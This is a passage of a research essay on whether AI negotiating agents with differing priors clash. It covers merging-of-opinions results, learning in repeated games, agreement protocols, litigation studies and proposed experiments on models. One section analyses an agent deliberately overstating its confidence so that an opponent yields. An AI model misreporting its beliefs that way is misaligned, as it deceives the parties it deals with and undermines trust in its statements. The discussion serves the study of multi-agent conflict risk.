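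Memory, private data and different users could widen the gap. One company's agent may have records of hundreds of suppliers who backed down, while another company's agent has records of hundreds who didn't. In principle the agents could remove this difference by sharing their records, but the companies may have good reasons not to let them. These experiments mostly used short prompts and no such records, so they provide little evidence about how far the beliefs of deployed agents have diverged.

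### How to measure the difference

The most useful experiment would be to ask models from different developers about the same encounter. Suppose agent A, which runs on one developer's model, is about to play the demand game against agent B, which runs on another's. The researcher gives a fresh copy of each model the same description of the encounter and asks for the probabilities that both agents lock, only A locks, only B locks, and neither locks. The copies are not playing, so they have no private information about their own plans.

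If A's model gives a 70% probability to only A locking, and B's model gives 70% to only B locking, their priors differ in the dangerous direction. Asking each agent about "my opponent" would hide this difference. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, already records some of the data the researcher would need. At each step, an agent privately reports its estimate of the other side's limit and the probabilities that the other side is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

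The researcher could also ask the agents that are playing, and check their answers against their choices. An agent should lock in a demand for 6 only if it thinks the chance of its opponent locking is below 1/5. If the researcher secretly lets it demand 7 while the opponent's options stay the same, the threshold becomes 1/3. An agent that locks at 7 but not at 6 therefore puts the chance between 1/5 and 1/3, provided it cares only about its payoff. By repeating the game many times, the researcher could measure how often each outcome occurs and how wrong each model's prior is.

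To find the cause of any difference, the researcher could give two copies of one pretrained model different post-training, and give two different pretrained models the same post-training. Adding memories of earlier negotiations to some copies would show how much experience changes their expectations.

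## Whether evidence and conversation would remove the difference

Two agents that start with different beliefs about each other may not keep them for long. They can watch how others negotiate, learn from their own encounters, and talk. Economists often defend the common prior assumption on the grounds that experience removes initial differences. (None of this helps an updateless agent, which keeps to the plan its prior recommended.)

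### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem on this subject in 1962. It concerns two agents with different priors who watch the same endless stream of data. If neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, both can be certain in advance that their predictions about the entire future of the stream will become as close as we like.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* uses a coin of unknown bias to illustrate how shared evidence can narrow a difference in priors. After k heads in n tosses, a skeptic gives heads a probability of (1 + k)/(9 + n) on the next toss, and an optimist gives it (8 + k)/(9 + n). Before any tosses, these probabilities are 11% and 89%. The gap is 7/(9 + n), so after 600 tosses it is about one percentage point.

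Suppose the observers watch encounters instead of tosses, and a new kind of agent really locks in its demand in one encounter out of ten. The observer who started at 11%, already below the demand game's threshold of 1/5, would lock in its own demand from the beginning. The one who started at 89% would need to see about 62 encounters before doing the same. If the new agent locked in its demand 19% of the time, that observer would need about 620.

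The proof uses the ratio between the probabilities that the two agents gave to the data so far. Under Blackwell and Dubins's condition, this ratio settles at some positive number. If the agents were still making different predictions, new data would keep favoring one of them and the ratio would keep moving, so their predictions must match once it has settled. With a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the ratio settles near 76 to 1 in the optimist's favor.

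The theorem doesn't strictly cover that coin, because a prior spread over every possible bias gives zero probability to a bias of exactly 65%. Other results do cover such cases. *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows, for instance, that predictions about the near future can converge if an agent's prior is merely spread around the truth.

The condition matters more when agents are dogmatic. Suppose one agent is certain that the new agent locks exactly 10% of the time, and another is certain that the figure is exactly 30%. After a million encounters, they will still predict 10% and 30%. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* presents failure to merge as typical among all the priors agents could have, and concludes that a theory of learning needs real restrictions on beliefs. The restriction is mild when an agent is learning a simple frequency, since it only has to keep an open mind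 about the number, but much more demanding when the agent is learning an opponent's whole strategy.

### Reading the same evidence differently

Agents can agree about what they will observe next and still disagree about what it means. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that such disagreements can last forever even when each agent is almost certain how to interpret the evidence.

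We can apply their main example to a negotiation. Two agents want to know whether a rival's developer trained it to lock in its demands. The first gives this a prior probability of 1/3 and the second 2/3. Both read the same endless series of test reports, each of which either flags the rival as rigid or doesn't. The first agent thinks the reports are right between 69.5% and 70.5% of the time, and the second thinks between 71.5% and 72.5%. Each also allows one chance in a thousand that the reports are worthless, in which case any share of flags is equally likely.

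| Long-run share of reports that flag the rival | First agent's final probability that the rival locks | Second agent's final probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **72%** | 1/3 | over 99.99% | 2/3 |
| **70%** | over 99.99% | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **50%** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **30%** | under 0.01% | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **28%** | 1/3 | under 0.01% | 1/3 |

If 70% of the reports flag the rival, the first agent sees the rate it expected and becomes practically certain. The second agent expected 72%. With unlimited data, it can't attribute the difference to chance, so it concludes that the reports are worthless and returns to its prior. The gap between the agents' beliefs never falls below 1/3. If 30% of the reports flag the rival, the first agent commits against it and the second stays flexible.

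Before reading anything, each agent was about 99.9% sure that it would learn the truth, and just as sure that the other wouldn't.

The example is artificial, since few agents would be so sure of a test's accuracy to within a percentage point. But Acemoglu and colleagues proved that for every standard model in which agents end up agreeing, an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty about the evidence can leave them far apart. Disagreement can last if the probability agents give to surprises falls off slowly as the surprises get larger, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution. The agents' beliefs may also grow closer for a long time before they separate again.

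This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because the two agents come to agree about how many future reports will flag the rival and disagree only about what the flags show. Agreement about frequencies is enough for an agent that only needs to predict more encounters like those it has already seen, but not for one that has records of a thousand small negotiations and now faces a large one.

### Learning how an opponent plays

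An opponent, unlike a coin, might change its behavior because someone is studying it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players of an endlessly repeated game can still learn to predict one another, even if they start with different priors. Each player's prior must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. Play then approaches a Nash equilibrium.

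Even a tiny grain of truth can limit the damage. Suppose an agent plays the demand game repeatedly against an opponent that always locks, and its prior gives that strategy a probability of one in a million. If the agent judges each round separately, it locks only when it puts the chance of the opponent locking below 1/5. Each time both lock, Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's probability for "always locks" by more than five. Nine such increases would push that probability above 1, which is impossible, so the agent can make this mistake at most eight times. Eight failed deals might be tolerable in routine trade, but not where a single failure would mean war.

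When both agents are learning, each can easily start with a prior that rules out how the other actually behaves. Suppose two identical agents each assume that the other locks with a fixed but unknown probability, and each locks only when its estimate of that probability is below 20%. Both begin as if they had seen one lock in ten rounds, an estimate of 10%, so both lock and they clash. After a second clash, each estimate is 3/12, or 25%, and both stay flexible. Each round without a lock then lowers the estimates, until they fall below 20% and both agents lock again. They clash in rounds 1, 2, 7, 12 and 17, and in every fifth round after that.

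Each agent's estimate approaches 20%, which is exactly how often the other locks. These frequencies match the equilibrium in which each agent locks at random one time in five. But these agents lock in the same rounds, so they clash one time in five rather than one time in 25, and average 4 a round instead of 4.8. Neither agent had considered an opponent that learns from the same history it does.

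Different priors would have helped the agents. If one had started at 15% instead of 10%, they would have clashed once, and then that agent would have yielded in every later round.

An agent that looked for patterns would notice the five-round cycle. But if both agents noticed it, each would expect the other to lock in round 22 and would stay flexible itself, which would break the pattern. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games no learning method can avoid this kind of feedback.

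Their example is a version of matching pennies. Two players, Ann and Bea, each choose heads or tails. Ann wins a prize if the choices match, and Bea wins one if they don't. The prize depends on what they chose, so Ann might win an ice cream for two heads and a milkshake for two tails. Neither player knows how much the other values each prize.

1. If Ann predicts that Bea will probably choose tails, Ann does best to choose tails for certain.
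2. If Bea predicts well, she foresees this and chooses heads, so Ann's prediction was wrong.
3. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random. A rational player does that only if she expects exactly the same payoff from heads and from tails.
4. By any given round there are only finitely many possible histories, so a player could have reached only finitely many different predictions. Her payoffs could be any numbers within a range. The chance that one of those predictions makes her exactly indifferent is zero.

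This argument applies to players who care only about the current round, but Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead. Their theorem covers two-player games that are nearly zero-sum and in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. The payoffs are drawn at random once, each player knows only its own, and the players learn only from each other's actions. For almost every draw, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever priors and learning rules they use. That player's predictions are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds.

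The demand game doesn't meet these conditions. It has equilibria that don't involve randomizing, and learners can settle into one, as the agents that started at 10% and 15% did. AI agents might also be able to inspect each other's code or payoffs, which the theorem assumes they can't do. Still, the theorem shows that repeated play between rational agents isn't always enough to give them accurate beliefs about each other.

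### The search for a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem raised the problem of finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. The class of coin-like strategies doesn't work, because the best response to a coin of unknown bias is to lock in during some rounds and not others, depending on what has happened so far, which is not a coin-like strategy. Several economists proved that other natural classes fail in similar ways.

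Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) solved the problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Their class contains every strategy a computer could carry out and optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. Players with beliefs of this kind approach a Nash equilibrium in any known repeated game. They can do so even without knowing which game they are playing if they use Thompson sampling. This means choosing among hypotheses at random, according to their current probabilities, and acting as if the chosen one were true.

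The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that agents can ask what a program would do, even if that program itself consults the oracle. Normally this leads to a contradiction, because a program could ask what it will do and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids this by selecting one consistent set of beliefs for all the players, and everyone knows which set it selects. Foster and Young's argument doesn't directly apply, because it needs payoffs from a continuous range, while Wyeth and colleagues consider games from a countable list.

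No computer could run the oracle exactly. A program could approximate it more and more closely, but could never compute how close the approximation was.

The players can have different priors over strategies, but in the proof they all consult the same oracle. The oracle is therefore a shared assumption, much like the common prior that usually ends the regress of beliefs. If two developers built approximations to different oracles, the theorem wouldn't show that their agents would learn to predict each other.

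### Learning that also removes the disagreement

Agents that learn enough about each other to reach an equilibrium may lose their other disagreements in the process. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to play Bayesian games*, used this point to criticize the common practice in economics of letting players have different priors about facts outside their control while assuming that they know each other's strategies. It is hard to see how players could have learned the strategies without also learning the facts.

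In one of their examples, two players each choose between a sure payoff of 3/4 and a bet on what a third player will do. The first player's bet wins 1 if the third player goes left, and the second player's bet wins 1 if it goes right. The third player sees a fair coin, and does best to go left on heads and right on tails. The first player is 90% sure of heads and the second is 90% sure of tails. If both know the third player's strategy, both bet, and each expects 0.9. But anyone who had watched the third player for long would have seen it go left half the time, and would take the sure payoff.

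Dekel and colleagues compare such models with self-confirming equilibria, in which each player does what is best by its own beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts them. If players see the full outcome of every round, including the moves made by chance, the only self-confirming equilibria are Nash equilibria with a common prior. If they see nothing, they can go on believing anything. Dekel and colleagues still think that some situations are better modeled without a common prior. They object to assuming that players have learned how the others play but not how likely the chance moves are.

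Disagreement can survive when the players avoid the outcomes that would settle it. Suppose two players each choose one of two projects, and anyone who works alone gets 0. The first player is certain that they would each gain 1 by working together on project X and lose 1 by working together on project Y. The second is certain of the reverse. So the first always chooses X and the second always chooses Y. Each works alone and gets 0 every time, as both expected, so neither has any reason to reconsider.

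This suggests that routine dealings between agents that can lock in demands are less worrying than rare ones. Agents that have traded with each other a thousand times will have learned a good deal about when the other gives way. Two agents meeting for the first time over something important won't have learned this, and neither will agents that deal with each other often but whose disputes have never reached the point where one must back down.

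### Threats that nobody tests

Threats often keep players from seeing evidence that would correct their beliefs. In Clifton's example, a Target that thinks the Threatener is committed with probability 0.5 gives in every time, so it never learns whether the Threatener was bluffing. A Target that puts the probability at 0.1 refuses and finds out. Experience therefore corrects Targets that underestimate the probability of commitment, sometimes disastrously, but not those that overestimate it. Acemoglu and colleagues mention the same problem in multistage games, where players can disagree indefinitely about what would happen in parts of the game they never reach.

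An agent might try to learn about untested threats from how its rival behaves elsewhere. Clifton explains in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* why this can fail however much data the agent has. A model is unidentifiable if another model predicts exactly the same observations, so no evidence can tell them apart.

Clifton's example is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers part of a sum of money, here 10, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Suppose that over many games a responder accepts unequal offers only above 2. It may refuse lower offers because it dislikes unfair treatment, or because it wants a reputation that will bring better offers later:

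| Explanation | Dislike of unfairness | Value of reputation | Lowest offer accepted in repeated games | Lowest offer accepted in a one-off game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly fairness** | 1.5 | 0.5 | just over 2 | just over 1.5 |
| **Mostly reputation** | 0.5 | 1.5 | just over 2 | just over 0.5 |

In repeated games, the responder's behavior depends only on the sum of the two motives, so both explanations fit the record equally well. They predict different behavior in a one-off game, where reputation is worthless.

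A new proposer who has studied the whole record now meets the responder once. Offering just over 1.5 is safe and leaves the proposer about 8.5. Offering just over 0.5 leaves it about 9.5 if the responder accepts. A proposer that is 90% sure of the reputation explanation expects about 8.55 from the lower offer, so it makes that offer. If the responder really cares about fairness, it refuses and both get nothing. A proposer that is only 85% sure expects about 8.08 from the lower offer, so it makes the safe one. The data can't change either proposer's probabilities, so only their priors explain why one risks getting no deal and the other doesn't.

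Clifton gives reasons to expect this problem to be worse between agents than in ordinary prediction. An agent has to consider what its rival believes about it, which multiplies the number of models that fit the data. Rivals may also want to stay unidentifiable, as when a bluffing Threatener tries to behave exactly like a committed one. Clifton recommends choosing priors carefully and having agents weigh all the models that fit. That would prevent some overconfident offers, but developers who choose their priors separately could still choose ones on opposite sides of the line.

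### How much talk it takes to agree

Agents with a common prior who keep announcing their probabilities end up agreeing, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked in 2005 how long this takes. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) reports his result that two such agents need at most about 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible states of the world.

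Nayebi then studied agents without a common prior. For two agents and one question, the bound is about

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the number of possible states. Since each state settles every relevant question, D doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact that matters. Suppose the agents want to be within five percentage points of each other with a probability of 90%. Ignoring constant factors, the two bounds are:

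| Yes-or-no facts that matter | Possible states | Messages with a common prior | Messages without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 1,024 | 4,000 | about 41,000 |
| **20** | about 1 million | 4,000 | about 1.1 million |
| **30** | about 1.1 billion | 4,000 | about 1.1 billion |

With N agents and M questions, the bound becomes MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

These conditions are generous because the agents are perfect Bayesians with unlimited computing power, they report honestly, and it is common knowledge what each could have learned in every state. In Nayebi's procedure, the agents exchange messages until their current beliefs are consistent with some common prior, adopt that prior, and then continue as in Aaronson's procedure.

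The proof for the first stage relies on the claim that, as long as agents disagree, one of them will soon hear a message that rules out more states. This may not hold if the agents don't share a prior. In the earlier example with nine states, two agents with different priors still disagreed after pooling all their information, and no single prior fitted both sets of beliefs. More messages wouldn't bring them to agree unless at least one was willing to give up its prior. The bound is better understood as applying to agents whose remaining differences can be traced to information, or who have agreed to compromise.

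*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) adds lower bounds on how much communication some cases require. The bounds use ν, a measure of the distance between priors. If one agent gives a stranger a 10% chance of being stubborn and another gives 5%, ν is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, counting the gap for both "stubborn" and "not stubborn". If the agents first work out a common prior and each bit of a message changes the odds by no more than a fixed factor, then in the worst case two agents need at least about Dν + log(1/ε) bits for each question, where D is the number of states. The extra communication due to different priors grows with both ν and D, so it may be small for agents whose priors began close together.

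Limits on computing power make agreement much harder to reach. Nayebi considers agents that can't calculate each other's expectations and have to estimate them by sampling. The time the procedure needs can then grow exponentially with the number of states, partly because two agents that disagree only about a very rare event would have to draw an enormous number of samples before one turned up. The exponential figures are mostly upper limits for one procedure, so real conversations could be much faster. But catastrophic conflict is supposed to be rare, so agents could disagree about it without noticing.

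### Calibration in place of a common prior

In *Tractable agreement protocols* (2025), Natalie Collina and colleagues replace the common prior with calibration. If an agent is calibrated, events it gives a 30% probability, for example, happen about 30% of the time. Calibration is easier to check than a prior because it depends only on a record of predictions and outcomes. The method also works for agents with limited computing power.

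Calibration can replace a common prior. Suppose two agents make forecasts every day and discuss them, and consider all the days on which the first ends at 1/3 and the second at 1/2. If the first is calibrated on those days, the event happens on a third of them. If the second is, it happens on half of them. These can't both be true, so agents that are calibrated in this strong sense can't keep disagreeing in the same way. The argument resembles the last step of Aumann's proof, with actual frequencies in place of the shared prior.

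The method needs many similar events whose outcomes both agents eventually see. It could lead two agents to agree on how often suppliers miss deadlines, but not on what would happen if someone resisted a threat that nobody has resisted before, because there is no outcome to compare with the forecasts.

Agreement alone would be weaker evidence of accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes, so two of them could discuss a question and both become more confident in a wrong answer. Copies of one model that had reached different probabilities through separate reasoning might narrow the difference by sharing that reasoning, but they could also settle on whichever argument came first.

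In the demand game, it matters less whether the agents' shared belief was accurate at first. If both expect the first agent to lock and the second to yield, each does best by acting as expected, and the belief becomes true. The agents need to agree on which of them will yield, but each would prefer that the other yield.

### Reasons to misstate beliefs

The discussion of conversation so far assumes that agents speak honestly, but in a negotiation each agent gains if the other thinks it is about to lock. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its opponent will lock, so it plans to stay flexible and expects a payoff of 4.5. If it could convince the opponent that it was 90% sure of winning and would therefore lock, the opponent would do best to yield. The agent could then lock safely and get 6. An agent that really was 90% sure would make the same announcement, so the opponent can't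 tell from the announcement alone whether it is true.

When an honest agent announces a probability, the announcement is informative because the agent would have said something else in other states. If an agent would claim to be confident whatever it believed, its claims rule out nothing, however many it makes. Nayebi therefore treats honest exchange as the best case and notes that strategic misreporting can only make agreement harder.

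This problem is smaller for questions in which neither side has a stake, such as how often a third party locks, and for evidence the other side can check. Instead of stating a probability, an agent could show its opponent authenticated records of its past negotiations. But if it can choose which records to show, it will choose the ones in which it held firm.

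## Whether differing beliefs make negotiations fail in practice

Lawsuits are a good place to look for negotiations that fail because of differing beliefs. Either side can refuse to settle and go to trial, so what each will accept depends on the verdict it expects. Yildiz's immediate agreement theorem doesn't cover negotiations with an outside option such as a trial.

Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, sets out the standard condition for failure. Suppose a defendant who loses must pay J. The plaintiff gives a plaintiff's verdict a probability of p₁, the defendant gives it p₂, and a trial would cost them c₁ and c₂. The plaintiff won't accept less than p₁J − c₁, and the defendant won't pay more than p₂J + c₂. No settlement satisfies both if

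p₁ − p₂ > (c₁ + c₂)/J

If the claim is for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000, they can settle as long as the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning is no more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's. If the plaintiff puts that chance at 70% and the defendant puts it at 40%, the plaintiff wants at least $60,000 and the defendant will pay at most $50,000. They go to court, which costs them $20,000 between them.

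### People who read the same evidence

In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published an experiment on whether differing beliefs cause negotiations to fail. Earlier experiments had shown that pairs whose forecasts of the verdict differed more were less likely to settle, but this could have been because stubborn people both expect good verdicts and bargain hard.

Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes the new design. Two participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Each knew that the other had the same pages. A judge had read them too and awarded $30,560, which the participants didn't know. They predicted the award, with a small bonus for accuracy, and named the settlement that a neutral person would consider fair. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Each side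 lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes of delay, up to $25,000, and the judge's award applied if they failed. (These were game dollars, and 10,000 of them were worth one real dollar.)

Some pairs learned which side they were on before reading the case, and others only after reading it and making their predictions. The researchers expected people who already had a side to interpret the evidence in its favor, and expected an unbiased estimate to be hard to shift once made. Pairs who knew their sides from the start failed to reach agreement more often, but the timing made no further difference once the researchers controlled for the gap between each pair's predictions.

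This is good evidence that the gap caused the failures. The time at which people learned their sides was random, so neither stubbornness nor private information about the case can explain the result. But learning their side early also changed what people thought was fair, which affects their goals as well as their forecasts. The experiment also doesn't separate different priors from error, since participants drew different conclusions from the same pages simply because they had been given different sides.

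The same group then tried to close the gap in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997). They gave the case to 49 pairs of business students, whose course grades depended on the result. Everyone knew their side from the start, but about half the pairs had to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating.

| | No list | Listed their own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
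| **Pairs** | 26 | 23 |
| **Pairs that settled** | 65% | 96% |
| **Average gap between the two predictions** | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| **Average legal fees per pair** | $27,308 | $13,478 |

(The gap is the plaintiff's prediction minus the defendant's.)

Differing forecasts of the award probably don't fully explain why some pairs failed to settle. The average gap between the two sides' forecasts was $41,800 among pairs that failed, compared with $6,562 among those that settled. But failing cost a pair $50,000 in fees, so by Yildiz's condition, a pair with the average gap could have found a deal at the start that both sides preferred to waiting for the judge. Negotiators may have held out because they expected the other side to give way, or because they thought the available deals were unfair.

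Listing weaknesses may have made the students readier to compromise, as well as changing their forecasts. Among those who did it, the remaining gap between a pair's forecasts had no relation to how long the pair took to settle. If the exercise had worked only by narrowing the gaps, pairs with larger gaps should still have taken longer. With so few pairs, though, the relationship could also have been too weak to detect.

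Simply telling people about the bias changed neither their forecasts nor how often they settled. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. According to Hanson's argument for common priors, each agent should be as suspicious of its own prior as of anyone else's, but these participants did not manage that.

Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, report that other researchers couldn't reproduce the benefit of listing weaknesses among practicing lawyers with real cases. In Stark and Milyavsky's own experiment with 468 law students, the exercise reduced bias in predictions of the verdict but not in views about a fair settlement. The paper also cites studies in which litigators were overconfident when they predicted verdicts.

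### When confidence changes what seems fair

Ideas of fairness can make negotiations fail even when there is no verdict to forecast. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate while a simulated strike cost both sides money. The more their ideas of a fair outcome favored themselves, the longer the strikes lasted. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review a field study that found the same bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The field study is weaker evidence about causes than the experiment because, as Autor points out, officials may have answered its survey strategically, and something else could explain both their answers and the strikes.

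Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, changed people's confidence directly. They gave half of their 190 participants an easy general knowledge quiz and the other half a hard one. People who take an easy quiz tend to overestimate their rank, because they forget that everyone else found it easy too. Each participant then had ten minutes to agree on how to divide a sum of money with a partner who had taken the same quiz. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. Pairs with better average ranks had 39 Swiss francs to divide, and the others had 20.

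After the easy quiz, 15% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 4% after the hard one. All the failures after the easy quiz were among pairs dividing the smaller sum, 28% of whom failed. There were only 95 pairs, so the overall rates represent about seven failures after the easy quiz and two after the hard one.

Failing to reach a deal was worth the same to everyone, so optimism about what would happen without one can't explain this result. The overconfident participants felt entitled to a larger share. The experiment shows that a belief can change what a negotiator will accept, but it doesn't isolate the effect of different priors, because each participant knew more about their own answers than about their partner's, and those who overrated themselves were making an error.

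Kokotajlo's warring AIs failed for a similar reason: they had committed to different standards of fairness. Making two agents' forecasts agree would not prevent that kind of clash.

### Arbitration

In final-offer arbitration, two sides that can't agree each submit an offer, and an arbitrator must choose one of them. In a 1983 experiment, negotiators gave their own final offer a 68% chance of being chosen, on average. Exactly one offer in each pair wins, so the true average is 50%. *Pretrial negotiations under optimism* treats this as evidence that the negotiators did not share a prior. If they had, private information could have made some of them confident, but it should have made others doubtful and left the average at 50%.

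In *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1987; journal version 1989), Bazerman and Farber asked whether such optimism explains how often real labor negotiations fail. In 1981, ten US states had laws requiring final-offer arbitration for disputes with some or all public employees, and another ten required conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator can impose any terms.

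Their test goes as follows:

1. An arbitrator's decision is uncertain. Negotiators who dislike risk will give up something to avoid it, which creates a range of deals that both sides prefer to arbitration.
2. Optimism shrinks this range. The wider the range would be if both sides had the same expectations, the more optimism it takes to eliminate it.
3. Bazerman and Farber calculated the range using a model fitted to arbitrators' decisions. In a middle case, it covered about 1.8 percentage points of wage increase under conventional arbitration and 0.7 points under final-offer arbitration.
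4. If optimism were the main cause of failure, negotiators should therefore settle more often under conventional arbitration. In fact, they settled more often under final-offer arbitration.

Bazerman and Farber concluded that optimism by itself doesn't adequately explain why negotiations fail, though they did not deny that it can make them fail. The simplest theories of private information fail the same test, because they also predict fewer disputes where disputes are more costly. Crawford's theory of commitment makes no clear prediction about the two systems, so these data neither support nor contradict it.

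One explanation that does fit requires no difference in beliefs. If a negotiator makes a concession, the other side may use it against them in front of the arbitrator. Both sides have more reason to hold back under conventional arbitration, because the best offers to present there are about five times as far apart in the middle case.

The test assumes that negotiators are equally optimistic under both systems, and it compares different states, whose negotiations may differ in other ways. Laboratory results point in the opposite direction. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) reports that a line of earlier experiments found fewer disputes under conventional arbitration, as Bazerman and Farber's calculation would predict if optimism were the cause. The field evidence therefore suggests that optimism does not fully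 explain labor disputes, but it may still have a substantial effect.

Yildiz agrees that optimism alone can't explain why negotiators delay, and argues that its effect depends on conditions such as deadlines and learning. Optimism before a deadline can explain why some cases settle just before trial. But it doesn't directly explain why two kinds of arbitration, both with deadlines, produce different settlement rates.

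A court or arbitrator's decision rule can also magnify a difference in beliefs. Suppose a plaintiff thinks a judge will rate the strength of a $100,000 claim at 60%, while the defendant expects 40%. If the judge awards the full amount for a rating above 50% and nothing for a rating below, the plaintiff expects an award of $100,000 and the defendant expects none. If the judge awards a share equal to the rating, they expect $60,000 and $40,000. With combined trial costs of $30,000, they can settle under the proportional rule but not under the all-or-nothing rule. Yildiz reports that James Andreoni and Ray Madoff found this effect both in theory and in an experiment. The choice between locking in a demand and staying flexible is also all-or-nothing, so a small difference in beliefs near the threshold can have a large effect.

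### Malpractice claims

Yildiz reports that Yasutora Watanabe estimated what the parties to malpractice lawsuits in Florida believed by fitting a model of optimism and learning to the cases. In these estimates, plaintiffs initially gave themselves a 96% chance of winning on average, while defendants put the plaintiffs' chance at 30%. Plaintiffs won about half the time.

Merlo and Tang (2019), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, studied 6,405 Florida cases. They found that patients were more optimistic and doctors more pessimistic when injuries were more severe, and that their combined optimism diminished. In an earlier version with 8,765 cases, Merlo and Tang (2016), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, estimated the following beliefs about whether the patient would win at trial:

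| Severity | Cases settled | Patient's average estimate | Doctor's average estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 75% | 45.7% | 42.4% | 3.3 points |
| **Medium** | 81% | 55.8% | 53.4% | 2.4 points |
| **High** | 84% | 88.4% | 83.9% | 4.5 points |
| **Death** | 85% | 90.5% | 87.8% | 2.7 points |

In their model, a case goes to trial when the gap multiplied by the potential compensation exceeds the defense costs that a settlement would save. For a $300,000 claim, a gap of three percentage points comes to $9,000. Most defendants could save more than that by settling, which fits the high settlement rates. The minority of cases that go to trial are those with an unusually large gap or unusually low costs.

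Watanabe's estimates imply an average gap of about 66 points, around twenty times as large as Merlo and Tang's, although both studies used Florida's records of malpractice cases. Some of the difference may be due to learning, because Watanabe's figures describe initial beliefs, while Merlo and Tang's describe beliefs at a later settlement conference. But the contrast also suggests that the estimated gap depends heavily on the model, since researchers have to infer beliefs from the payments and verdicts in the records.

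Neither set of estimates shows that different priors caused the trials. Merlo and Tang assume that neither side has private information, and their formula for beliefs allows only positive combined optimism. If private information caused some of the trials, their method would attribute those trials to optimism. However, according to Colzani and Santos-Pinto, two studies that compared the explanations, one of civil lawsuits and one of salary arbitration in baseball, found that optimism fitted the data better than models in which one side has private information.

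High-low contracts may be better evidence of separate priors. In these contracts, litigants agree on a minimum and a maximum payment and then go to trial anyway. Yildiz cites an analysis showing that this can be the best choice for cautious people who disagree about the likely verdict, because it lets them bet on the outcome while limiting their losses. Cautious people with a common prior should rarely want to pay for a trial just to make such a bet.

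Both sides in a negotiation can also make the same mistake. Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019) reports that in Merlo and Tang's cases, patients tended to be more confident, and doctors more pessimistic, when the doctor was board-certified. But patients were less likely to win against board-certified doctors. Because both sides were wrong in the same direction, this error would change the size of a settlement more than the chance of reaching one.

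Comparing verdicts with rejected offers shows how much failed negotiations can cost, but shows little about why they fail. Stark and Milyavsky describe a 2008 study of about 2,000 California trials in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants did worse than if they had accepted the other side's offer. Going to trial cost these plaintiffs an average of $43,100 and these defendants an average of $1.14 million. Lawyers' years of experience made no difference. But the study included only cases that had failed to settle, and rejecting an offer can be a sensible gamble even when the verdict turns out worse.

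### Negotiations between AI agents

The effect of differing beliefs is also hard to isolate among AI agents, because models from different developers may differ in their goals and skills too. In Affonso's tournament, models from different developers made demands that were mostly compatible on average, but individual pairs could still have clashed. If half the agents demand 30% of a resource and the other half demand 70%, the average demand is 50%, yet one in four randomly chosen pairs will clash because both agents demand 70%. The models also differed widely in how readily they cooperated, so even a measured clash rate would not show that beliefs were responsible.

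The motorcycle case experiment would be easy to repeat with AI agents. A researcher could give copies of one model the same case file and assign them sides either before or after they read it and predicted the award. A third group could make predictions without being assigned a side. The copies would have the same training and evidence, so any systematic gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions would come from their roles. An agent that represents a company is normally assigned its side before it reads about a dispute, and negotiations between people failed more often when sides were assigned in that order.

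According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk has run its first evaluations of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). These are changes to how all the parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies. The group is also building a benchmark for how well models understand and reason about SPIs. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow for the evaluations and discusses which behavior would count as unambiguously bad.

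These evaluations address an important part of the risk, since an agent that won't make rash commitments is less dangerous whatever it believes. But they don't measure belief, because a model might commit rashly if it is sure its rival will yield, if it doesn't understand the alternative, or if it values toughness for its own sake. To distinguish these reasons, researchers would also have to record what the model expected its rival to do.

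### An experiment that varies only beliefs

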